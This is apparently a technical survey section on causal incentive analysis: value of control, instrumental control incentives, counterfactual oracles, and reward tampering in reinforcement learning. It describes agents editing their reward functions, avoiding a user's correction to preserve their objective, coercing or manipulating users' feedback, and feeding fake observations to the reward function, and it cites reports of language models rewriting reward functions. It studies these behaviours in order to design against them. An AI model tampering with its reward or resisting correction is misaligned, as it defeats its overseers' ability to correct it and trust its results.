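Take a SCIM $\mathcal{M}$ with one decision and a variable $X$ other than that decision. Let $\mathcal{M}_g$ be the same model after a soft intervention that gives $X$ a new function $g$ with the same inputs as the old one. With $\mathcal{V}^*$ again standing for the highest expected utility that any policy can attain, $X$ has value of control if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) < \max_{g} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_g).$$ On the left, the agent chooses only its policy. On the right, it also chooses the function for $X$. The right-hand side can never be the smaller one, because the agent could always keep the old function.

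The calorie recommender shows why the definition allows new functions and not just constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user is active on half of all days and that the step count indicates the day's activity correctly 70 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if the recommendation fits the activity and 0 if it doesn't. The system does best by following the step count, which gives an average utility of 0.7. Fixing the step count at a constant would reduce the average to 0.5. A function that made the step count match the activity every day would raise it to 1, so the step count has value of control.

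The graph test again uses the minimal reduction, the diagram without its nonrequisite information links. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a single-decision CID admits value of control for $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. A weaker condition, that $X$ must be an ancestor of some utility node, goes back to Shachter's 1986 paper. The estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count meets only the weaker condition. It is an ancestor of fitness because the system receives it as an input and then makes a recommendation that affects fitness, but the input is nonrequisite, so improving the estimate has no benefit.

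The soundness proof reuses the lemma that some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite observation. The lemma still applies after $X$ is given any new function, so the changed model also has an optimal policy of this kind. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to a utility, that policy has the same expected utility under the original function, so the change cannot raise the agent's maximum expected utility.

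Proving the test complete requires, for every graph that passes it, a model in which $X$ has value of control. If the path avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. Setting $X$ to 1 then adds 1 to the utility. If the path runs through the decision, the coin model from the previous section works if $X$ is normally 0. In that model, the agent has to match a coin $S$ and observes $W = X \cdot S$. When $X$ is 0, the observation reveals nothing about the coin, and the agent averages 0 whatever it does. Setting $X$ to 1 reveals the coin, so the agent scores 1 every time.

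Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish two reasons for wanting control, which correspond to the two constructions, by the path from $X$ to the utility. If the path doesn't pass through the decision, the agent would gain from *direct control*. For example, more physical activity makes the user fitter whatever the system recommends. If the path passes through the decision, the agent may instead want *control for information*. Upgrading the tracker's firmware improves the recommendation by making the step count more accurate, though the upgrade doesn't itself make the user fitter.

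Control for information requires both a path through the decision and an undirected path from $X$ to the utility that stays open given the decision and the observations. Without the second path, the improved input would carry no useful information. For the firmware, the second path is firmware → step count ← activity → fitness, which is open because the step count is a collider that the system observes. One variable can have both kinds of value. For example, the system could benefit in both ways from controlling a coach who persuades the user to exercise and to wear the tracker properly.

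A variable can have value of control without value of information, or the reverse. The tracker's designer had no value of information but has value of control, because a more skilful designer would have built a better tracker. The dirty gym clothes had value of information but have no value of control, because dirtying them will not make their owner fitter.

### The opponent's resignation

The 2019 paper called positive value of control an *intervention incentive* and used it to identify which parts of the world an agent would like to influence. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that this includes events the agent cannot bring about. In their example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could produce one, because the power to dictate a resignation would raise the program's best attainable score. They concluded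 that the concept overstates the incentives that shape a policy.

The objection is right about prediction, and the 2019 paper partly anticipates it. Everitt and colleagues remark that we may wish gravity were weaker, though there is little we can do about it. They keep such cases because a diagram is only an approximation. For instance, the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code, which in principle lets a player change the score by bypassing the game. A designer's diagram would probably have no arrow for that. Value of control is therefore still useful for listing the variables that would need protection if the diagram turned out to lack an arrow. Predicting what an agent will do when the diagram is correct requires a notion that accounts for the agent's abilities.

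### Two copies of the decision

It is hard to define in terms of behaviour what it means for an agent to have a reason to control a variable $X$ that it already influences. Giving the agent full control of $X$ would only measure value of control again. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains the solution using two imagined copies of the agent's decision, one that influences the world only through $X$ and one that influences it in every other way. $X$ has an instrumental control incentive if the setting of the first copy affects utility.

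The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ expresses this. It is the utility that would result if the agent decided as its policy dictates, but $X$ took the value that it would have had under another decision $d$. With the alternative decision made explicit, the definition runs as follows. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$, meaning a particular set of observed values, if, whichever optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent follows, at least one decision $d$ satisfies

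$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0.$$

In causal inference, this expected difference is called a *natural indirect effect*, the effect of a treatment on an outcome through one intermediate variable. The incentive definition also requires the effect to be nonzero under all optimal policies.

Carey and colleagues published this idea in 2020 under the name "control incentive", and the 2021 paper renamed it. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes many of these researchers, lists the 2019 and 2020 papers as superseded by the 2021 one. The wording of the definition also changed in two places.

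One change is that the 2020 definition requires some alternative decision $d$ to satisfy the inequality for each optimal policy, while the 2021 definition states the inequality without specifying $d$. The 2021 completeness proof does use a specific alternative, $d = 0$, where the optimal decision is 1. The 2020 reading works better, because hardly any variable would have an incentive if the inequality had to hold for every $d$. When a policy always chooses $d$, setting the decision to $d$ changes nothing through $X$.

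One also cannot fix a single $d$ in advance for all optimal policies. Suppose a recommender's posts always produce the matching mood, and its user clicks exactly when the post matches their mood. Calm and heated posts then both always get a click, so showing either is optimal. If the policy is to show the calm post, $d$ must be the heated one, because a calm post shown to an agitated user gets no click. The reverse holds if the policy is to show the heated post. The mood therefore matters under both policies, but showing this requires a different $d$ for each.

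The 2021 definition also requires the inequality to hold in the same context for every optimal policy, whereas the 2020 definition let the context differ between policies. With a single decision, this change doesn't affect whether an incentive exists in some context. An optimal policy then consists of a separate optimal choice for each context that can occur. If every context had an optimal choice for which the inequality failed, combining those choices would give an optimal policy for which it failed in every context, so the 2020 definition would not be met either.

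The graph test for an instrumental control incentive is simpler than the one for value of control. A single-decision CID admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every setting of the noise. If there is no path from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ changes no utility. Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$, so there is no incentive. Conversely, if the path exists, let each variable after $D$ on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1, and giving $X$ the value it would have had under $d = 0$ reduces the utility to 0.

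Any diagram that passes this test also passes the test for value of control. A variable downstream of the decision cannot also be upstream of it, because that would create a cycle. Its path to the utility therefore does not go through the decision, so removing nonrequisite information links leaves the path intact.

Because the diagrams ban cycles, control for information also can never be the basis of an instrumental control incentive in a single-decision diagram, since it requires a variable upstream of the decision. This seems odd for a system that could upgrade its own tracker today to recommend better tomorrow. To represent that system, one has to treat its whole policy as the single decision, which places the tracker's firmware downstream. Everitt and colleagues note that, in general, this method makes it impossible to tell which of the system's decisions an incentive belongs to.

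### The recommender solved

In the opening section's recommender example, a calm post gets a click with probability 0.5 and a heated one with probability 0.9. The only optimal policy is to show the heated post every time, since any chance of showing the calm one lowers the average click rate.

To test for an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion $O$, keep the heated post but give the user the opinion that a calm post would have produced. A settled user clicks on a heated post with probability 0.4. So

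$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{O_{\text{calm}}}] = 0.4 \neq 0.9 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}],$$

and the incentive is present.

To assess value of control, suppose the system could also choose how the user's state depends on the post. The user has two possible states, so there are four possible rules for this dependence.

| Rule for the user's state | Clicks, calm post | Clicks, heated post | Best attainable |
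|---|---|---|---|
| Calm settles, heated agitates (the actual rule) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always settled | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Always agitated | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Calm agitates, heated settles | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A rule that picks the user's state at random only averages these figures, so it cannot beat 0.9 either. Value of control is zero because the system already brings about the opinion that suits it best. The graph has to admit value of control for the user's opinion, but this model doesn't have it. Someone who audited the recommender only for value of control would find nothing, even though the system agitates every user.

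This clean separation requires perfect control. If the heated post agitated only 80 per cent of users and left the rest settled, it would earn $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. The system would then gain 0.10 from being able to agitate everybody, so the user's opinion would have value of control as well as an instrumental control incentive. Real recommenders surely fall into this second case.

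The fall from 0.9 to 0.4 is only one possible measure of how much the system gains by agitating people. It attributes a gain of 0.5 to the change in opinion, although switching from the calm post to the heated one gains only 0.4 in total. If one starts instead from the calm post and gives the user the agitated state, clicks rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. The two measurements differ because heated posts and agitated users each add much more to clicks when they occur together. The definition starts from the optimal policy, which is enough to determine whether an incentive exists, but the size of the incentive can reasonably be measured in more than one way.

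The result also depends on a row of the click table that never occurs in normal operation. Suppose a heated post would get 0.9 whether the user was settled or agitated, and a calm post 0.5. Logs of posts, states and clicks would look the same as before under any policy. But opinion would no longer affect clicks, so opinion would have neither an instrumental control incentive nor value of control. An appendix to the 2021 paper uses a pair of diagrams that differ in this way to argue that both notions require fully causal arrows, and that older, weaker standards for influence diagrams aren't enough.

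The recommender example in the 2021 paper has more nodes. The system receives a model of the user's original opinions and chooses which posts to show. The posts change the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The original opinions and the model both admit value of control, because different opinions or a better model might yield more clicks, but they admit no instrumental control incentive, because the choice of posts can't affect either of them. Only the changed opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility.

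A recommender might benefit from changing a user's opinions if the change makes the user easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Similarly, in the calorie example, the system could score 1 without a tracker if the user was active every day. The diagram shows only that clicks could work this way, and whether they do depends on the users. Both papers suggest changing the objective so that altered opinions don't raise the system's score, as a later section explains.

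### Side effects and intentions

A system without an instrumental control incentive on a variable may still change it a great deal. Suppose a recommender earns clicks by agitating users, who then quarrel with their families, and the quarrels have no effect on clicks. The optimal recommender causes many quarrels, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because no path leads from quarrels to the utility. The definition excludes such side effects on purpose. The distinction makes little practical difference to the families unless the designer finds a way to earn clicks without agitating users. The objective would then give the system no reason to keep causing quarrels.

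Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on a proxy for it leads to the same decisions. For example, a recommender may have no incentive to cause quarrels but a strong incentive to agitate people. Someone who checked only for an incentive to cause quarrels would not expect the quarrels that result from the agitation.

The definition also includes some effects that the agent would be better off without, because it requires only that the utility change, in either direction. Suppose the recommender's heated post now gets 0.95 clicks from a settled user and 0.9 from an agitated one, while a calm post gets 0.5 and 0.3. The optimal post is still heated. If the system showed that post but the user's opinion were what a calm post would have made it, clicks would rise from 0.9 to 0.95. The system therefore has an instrumental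 control incentive on opinion, even though agitating the user reduces clicks and so works against its objective.

People make this same distinction when they talk about intention, and several formal accounts try to capture it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) use influence diagrams to define which variables an optimal policy seeks to influence, by considering the effect of deleting nodes from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider this notion more refined than their own because it picks out only the variables that determine what the optimal policy does. However, they also find that it lacks a proper formal definition and doubt that it applies to every diagram.

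According to Everitt and colleagues' summary, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) consider a related question, whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. The graph condition is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, but the two concepts can give different results in an individual model. With the changed numbers, the heated post does better whether the user stays settled (0.95 against 0.5) or stays agitated (0.9 against 0.3), so the system's influence on opinion does not affect its choice.

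With the original numbers, a user who stayed settled whatever the post would click more on the calm post than on the heated one, 0.5 against 0.4. The system would then switch to the calm post, which suggests that it shows heated posts in order to agitate the user. But a user who stayed agitated would click more on the heated post, 0.9 against 0.6, so the system would keep showing it. A test of this kind has to specify the state in which the user is held, because in this model the result depends on it.

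*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) gives a further account of intention in causal models. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, the paper connects this account to a behavioural characterisation that can be applied to language models. That would be useful to someone examining a trained system without an agreed diagram of its objective. Instrumental control incentives suit an earlier stage, when a designer wants to know which variables an optimal system might act through. Including a few effects that turn out to work against the system's objective does little harm for that purpose, although it would be a mistake to report each effect as a goal.

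A system can act as if it had an instrumental control incentive even when it has none by the definition. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic architecture, a learning method in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* scores them. The actor's utility is the score, which in the diagram does not depend on the state of the world that the action produces. By the single-agent definition, the actor therefore has no incentive to control that state. But the critic's objective is to predict the reward, which does depend on what the action does to the world. A well-trained critic gives high scores to actions that bring about rewarding states, so the actor chooses them. Analysing the actor alone, with the critic held fixed, leaves out how the critic's adaptation affects the actor's choices.

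### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

Some researchers have proposed limiting the dangers of advanced AI by building systems that only answer questions. Such a system affects the world only through its answers, and its sole objective is to be correct. Everitt and colleagues (2019) use an intervention-incentive analysis to show that this design restricts the system less than it seems to. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, the prediction may cause investors to lose confidence and the company to fail.

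The diagram has a query, an answer, a state of the world and a reward. The system observes the query and then chooses the answer, which is the decision. The answer affects the world because people read it. The reward depends on the query, the answer and the world. There is a path answer → world → reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

In a hypothetical example, the system earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The company fails with probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast, 0.8 if people read that it will fail, and 0.25 if they read that it will survive. Forecasting failure then earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average and forecasting survival earns $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so the optimal answer is that the company will fail. If the system gave that answer but the probability of failure were 0.25, as it is after a forecast of survival,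 the expected reward would drop to −0.5. The incentive is therefore present, and by giving the most accurate answer the system probably ruins a company that would probably have survived.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*. After someone submits a query, the operators flip a biased coin. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0, however good the answer was. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives the system a reward of 1 or −1.

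The 2019 paper draws a separate diagram for each outcome of the coin. With heads, no arrows lead to the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing the world. With tails, the world still affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. Everitt and colleagues describe this as separating incentive from ability, because whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the means. They use "incentive" in the 2019 sense of value of control, and the state of the world still has value of control when the coin lands tails. In the later terminology, neither diagram has an instrumental control incentive on the world.

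Putting both outcomes into one diagram with a node for the coin would hide this. The answer affects the world in some cases and the world affects the reward in others, so the combined graph contains the path answer → world → reward and admits the incentive. But for every setting of the noise, at least one of those two effects is absent, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$ under every policy. The graph test therefore flags an incentive that the model's functions rule out. The test can rule out an incentive only if the modeller draws the graph in enough detail.

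The scheme works in the bankruptcy example because the system earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer. In that case, forecasting failure earns −0.4 on average and forecasting survival earns 0.4, so the optimal answer is now that the company will survive. Making tails rare lowers the average reward but doesn't change which answer is best, so the operators can read most of the answers, as long as the system still learns from the few they don't read.

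However, the system now predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which may be wrong once people have read it. A forecast of next week's share price, for example, could be accurate if nobody saw it but useless to traders who act on it.

The coin has value of control. If the operators read nine answers in ten, the system's average reward is 0.04, and a coin that always landed tails would raise this to 0.4. But the system has no instrumental control incentive on the coin as long as its answer doesn't influence how the coin lands. The same condition applies to the machine that compares the answer with the truth. A system that could influence either one could earn more reward by doing so than by predicting bankruptcies.

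## Tampering with the reward process

The counterfactual oracle works only as long as its answers cannot influence the coin or the machine that checks them. The same concern applies to any system that learns from rewards, because a capable enough agent might be able to influence the program that computes the reward, the computer it runs on, the sensor it reads and any person who corrects it. *Reward tampering* is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses influence diagrams to trace where the incentive to tamper comes from and to compare designs that might remove it. Everitt and Hutter revised the paper in 2021, and the peer-reviewed journal version adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors.

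Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward program to keep working as agents become more capable, because such agents may find ways around most defences. They look instead for objectives that give the agent nothing to gain by tampering.

### Gaming and tampering

In *reward gaming*, an agent exploits a mistake in the reward without altering the process that computes it. For example, a boat that earns points for passing markers on a course might circle past the same few markers forever. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that determines the reward, say by editing the program that counts the points. It can then score well without changing the world to meet its original objective.

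In *input tampering*, the rule stays the same but the agent feeds it false information. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. Everitt and Hutter count this as a special kind of gaming, since an unaltered rule rewards the wrong thing. It differs from other gaming because the agent breaks the normal relationship between the facts and the rule's input. The circling boat doesn't do this, because its sensors correctly report that it is passing markers.

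The 2019 version of the paper also treated *feedback tampering* separately, where the agent influences the people whose feedback trains the reward function, perhaps by manipulating them or stopping them from giving feedback. The revision counts user feedback among the things that can change the reward function, so it deals with both problems together.

### A reward function that the agent can change

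A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a task with several steps. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and the agent maximises the total reward.

Everitt and Hutter draw this as a diagram with three states, $S_1$ to $S_3$, two actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a reward for each state. They then add a node $\Theta_t$ at each step for the *implemented* reward function, the one that the computer actually runs, and a single node $\Theta_*$ for the *intended* one. The agent receives the reward on the left, while the designer had the one on the right in mind:

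$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

Each $\Theta_{t+1}$ has arrows from $\Theta_t$, $\Theta_*$, $S_t$ and $A_t$. The arrow from $\Theta_*$ represents corrections by the user, and the one from $A_t$ represents the agent's influence.

Two kinds of path now lead from the first action to later rewards. Some run through the states, such as $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ or $A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, and the user wants the agent to earn its reward through these. Others, such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, run through the reward function. By the path test from the previous section, the diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. Everitt and Hutter call this an *instrumental goal*, and they apply the test to diagrams with several decisions, which the single-decision theorems do not cover.

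Their example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, determine what the objects are worth:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial parameters are reversed. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters. Each parameter also has a tile, and standing on it flips that parameter's sign. The intended behaviour is to gather diamonds without avoiding the user's tile or visiting the parameter tiles.

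The published layout has one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the reward at each step depends on the parameters as follows.

| Parameters | Diamond only | Both rocks only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent at step $k$ maximises the sum of the rewards it will receive, $\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $m$ is the last step. It does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything, for a reward of 3. Everitt and Hutter claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. For example, the agent would gain nothing by tampering if the implemented function already gave every state the maximum reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic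 General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some language models have rewritten their own reward functions, in under one per cent of cases and after artificial training. A later section examines such evidence.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and Hutter trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function in force now. Its objective at step $k$ changes from $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ to

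$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ changes. Since $\Theta_k$ comes before the action at step $k$, the agent cannot affect it. A different current reward function might be easier to satisfy, so $\Theta_k$ can have value of control, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

This design needs *query access*, meaning the agent can run the reward function on states that have not occurred. It also makes the agent's behaviour inconsistent over time. If the parameters change halfway through, an agent that has been pushing rocks into the goal area will start taking them out again. The agent's response to this depends on whether it plans for such changes.

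An *anticipating* agent takes them into account. Everitt and Hutter call it "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) and draw it as a series of agents, one per step, each with its own reward function. The first agent treats the second agent's action as an event to predict, like the patient's choice in the clinic's diagram. The first agent has a reason to influence the later reward function because of the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $R_3$ is the reward as the first agent scores it. It plans by working backwards from the last step to find what each later decision would be under each possible reward function.

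In the gridworld, the anticipating agent scores every outcome by the initial parameters. If it lets the user correct them, it will later gather only the diamond, which scores −1. If it flips the diamond parameter, it will gather everything, which scores 1. If it leaves the parameters alone, it will gather both rocks, which scores 2. It therefore gathers rocks and avoids both the parameter tiles and the user, so it doesn't tamper to collect easy reward, but it also prevents the user from fixing a mistake. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their objectives, and this agent is an exact example.

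An *ignoring* agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if the current reward function would govern all its later actions, although those actions will actually follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. The idea comes from work on interruptible learning algorithms, which the next section discusses. In the diagram of this agent's objective, no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward the agent optimizes, so it has no instrumental goal to change or preserve the reward function.

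In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) had earlier described this as a difference between two interventions. The anticipating agent evaluates a policy $\pi$ by predicting what follows from $do(\pi_k = \pi)$, which sets the policy to $\pi$ now but allows later events to modify it. The ignoring agent predicts what follows from $do(\pi_{k:\infty} = \pi)$, which sets the policy to $\pi$ now and at every later step.

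In the gridworld, the ignoring agent expects to end up with two rocks whether or not it meets the user. It takes the shortest route from the start, which crosses the user's tile. The user then corrects the parameters, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. This good result depends partly on the layout. If the user stood in a distant corner, the same agent would gather rocks, because it has no reason to seek out a correction.

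An ignoring agent can also do harm that a correction comes too late to prevent. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that could start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function after that. An ignoring agent starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards diamonds. It is also unlikely to protect its reward function from accidents, whereas an anticipating agent would. The choice between them depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

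Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the current-function design in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a variant of the gridworld where the agent can push a word that determines which objects earn reward. The word initially favours diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and then collect rocks. An agent that kept separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and maximised whichever the current word favoured, did not tamper. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did better at collecting diamonds. The experiment shows that a simple learning algorithm can implement the design. It does not test whether the agent would accept a correction, since the reward function was right from the start.

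### How the assumptions can fail

These conclusions depend on three assumptions about missing arrows, namely that the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative. All three must hold for preserving the reward function to be the anticipating agent's only reason for influencing it. The conclusion about the ignoring agent requires only that the reward function be private and state-based.

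A reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow leads from any $\Theta_t$ to a state. It is not private if other parties can inspect it. An agent that wants a trading partner's cooperation might then rewrite its reward function to look more cooperative. The diagram would gain the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, which gives even an ignoring agent a reason to tamper.

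The implemented reward function is *uninformative* if it does not help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. This condition fails if the user's intentions also affect events, because the implemented function partly reflects those intentions. An anticipating agent might then alter its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An ignoring agent has no such reason, as long as it assumes when planning that it will not observe later reward functions.

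The *state-based* assumption requires the reward at each step to depend on the state at that step and not on the reward function in use at the time. If a designer who wants a compliant agent adds a bonus for every correction the agent accepts, the reward depends on changes to the reward function, and the agent can earn more by provoking corrections.

Everitt and Hutter accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. They argue that knowing the assumptions still lets a designer judge, case by case, how badly each one fails and what the consequences are.

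### Learning the intended reward

The current-function designs use whatever reward function is in force. *Direct learning* does without the implemented function, at least conceptually, and has the agent maximise the intended reward, $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The agent cannot observe $\Theta_*$, so it infers it from data $D_t$ that the user provides, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is one such design.

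The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, which is a fact about what the user intended, but it can affect the data and thereby the reward, along the path $A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Every path from the data to a reward goes through one of the agent's own later actions, so the agent can benefit from influencing the data only by making those actions better informed. This *control for information* cannot be an instrumental control incentive in a single-decision diagram. Everitt and Hutter claim that the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. This claim needs the same three assumptions as before, with the data in place of the implemented reward function.

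The agent can't plan to push its conclusions in a convenient direction, because of a basic property of Bayesian updating. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, its expected future belief equals its present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) \mid \pi\right] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. Asking an honest user will change the probability of diamonds to either 1 or 0, with equal chance, so the average stays at one half. Asking someone the agent knows to be a fool who always recommends both will leave the probability at one half.

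In the gridworld, a direct learning agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The incentive to learn is usually desirable, though Everitt and Hutter note that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

A more serious difficulty is that the designer must specify how the data depends on the user's intentions, because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$ and so cannot learn this relationship from experience. One proposal is to assume that the user acts roughly rationally in pursuing the intended task, but that does not describe a user whom the agent has deceived or coerced. If the agent's model treats coerced answers as honest, the equation still holds within the model, so the agent doesn't expect coercion to favour either answer. But if it does coerce the user into saying "rocks", it will believe the answer. The danger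 is greater if the designer combines this naive inference with a separate, accurate predictor of what users say under pressure. The agent can then foresee which answer coercion will produce, and the equation no longer protects the user.

Direct learning is also easy to program wrongly. A natural shortcut is to form a best guess about the intended reward from the data so far and score all simulated futures by that guess. This produces an ignoring agent, which has no incentive to ask the user anything. The program must instead score each simulated future by what the agent would have learned about the intended reward by the end of it.

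In the *counterfactual* design, the agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde{\Theta}_t)$, where $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ is the reward function that would have been implemented if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. This avoids the need to specify how data relates to intentions. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward people would have written had they never turned it on, writing the message itself doesn't help, because its own message is no evidence of what they would have written.

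The diagram for this design has two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. Here too, every path from a real update of the reward function to a reward goes through the agent's own actions. Under the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is therefore to make it more informative about its counterfactual version. The design works only if the agent can learn what process produces the user's corrections, and if that process is the same in both copies.

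In the gridworld, suppose the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, and the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the parameters under this policy, so it gathers diamonds. If the safe policy were instead to stand still at the start, the user would not have corrected the parameters in the hypothetical case, and the agent would gather rocks.

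| Agent | Reward function it uses to score the future | What it does in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The one in force at each later step | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipating changes | The one in force now, with later actions following later functions | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | The one in force now, as if it governed all later actions | Neither avoids the user nor flips the parameters, and gathers diamonds |
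| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from the user's data | Visits the user to learn the task, and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that would have resulted from the safe policy | Predicts the user's correction, and gathers diamonds |

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises these remedies as removing causal links to eliminate the instrumental control incentive. Some can be combined. For example, Everitt and Hutter suggest an agent that learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. It would seek information about its task, but would not resist if the learning went wrong and the user replaced the process. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) deals with agents that can influence every source of feedback. Its method trains on approval collected through a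 procedure decoupled from the agent's own behaviour. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives the right incentives for one natural class of corruptions, and report that it scales to complex 3D environments.

### Fooling the reward function's inputs

None of these designs prevents an agent from feeding misleading observations to a sound reward function. To model this, Everitt and Hutter let the reward depend on an observation $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change when a robot turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ shows that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to do so.

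In their version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The best strategy is to fill all four positions with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that trained systems in a tomato-watering grid show gaps between observed and hidden reward that are consistent with this kind of exploit.

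If the agent and its reward function share a camera, an agent that tampers with the camera also blinds itself. Separate sensors remove this drawback, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

The remedy for reward functions is harder to apply here, where the agent would have to score the future by its current observation function. A reward function can be run on any string of bits, but the input to a camera is a state of the world, and it is much harder to find out what the camera would show in a state that has not occurred.

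A designer could instead base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it has followed that policy. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that takes one step up, then goes right, then stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knew the right policy could program that policy directly. A practical reward function would have to detect success without prescribing the steps.

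A second approach, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. A planning agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will observe. In the gridworld, the agent's first observations are genuine and it can later remove the fake diamonds, so it has reason to keep track of where the real ones are. A reward computed from those beliefs can exclude the fakes.

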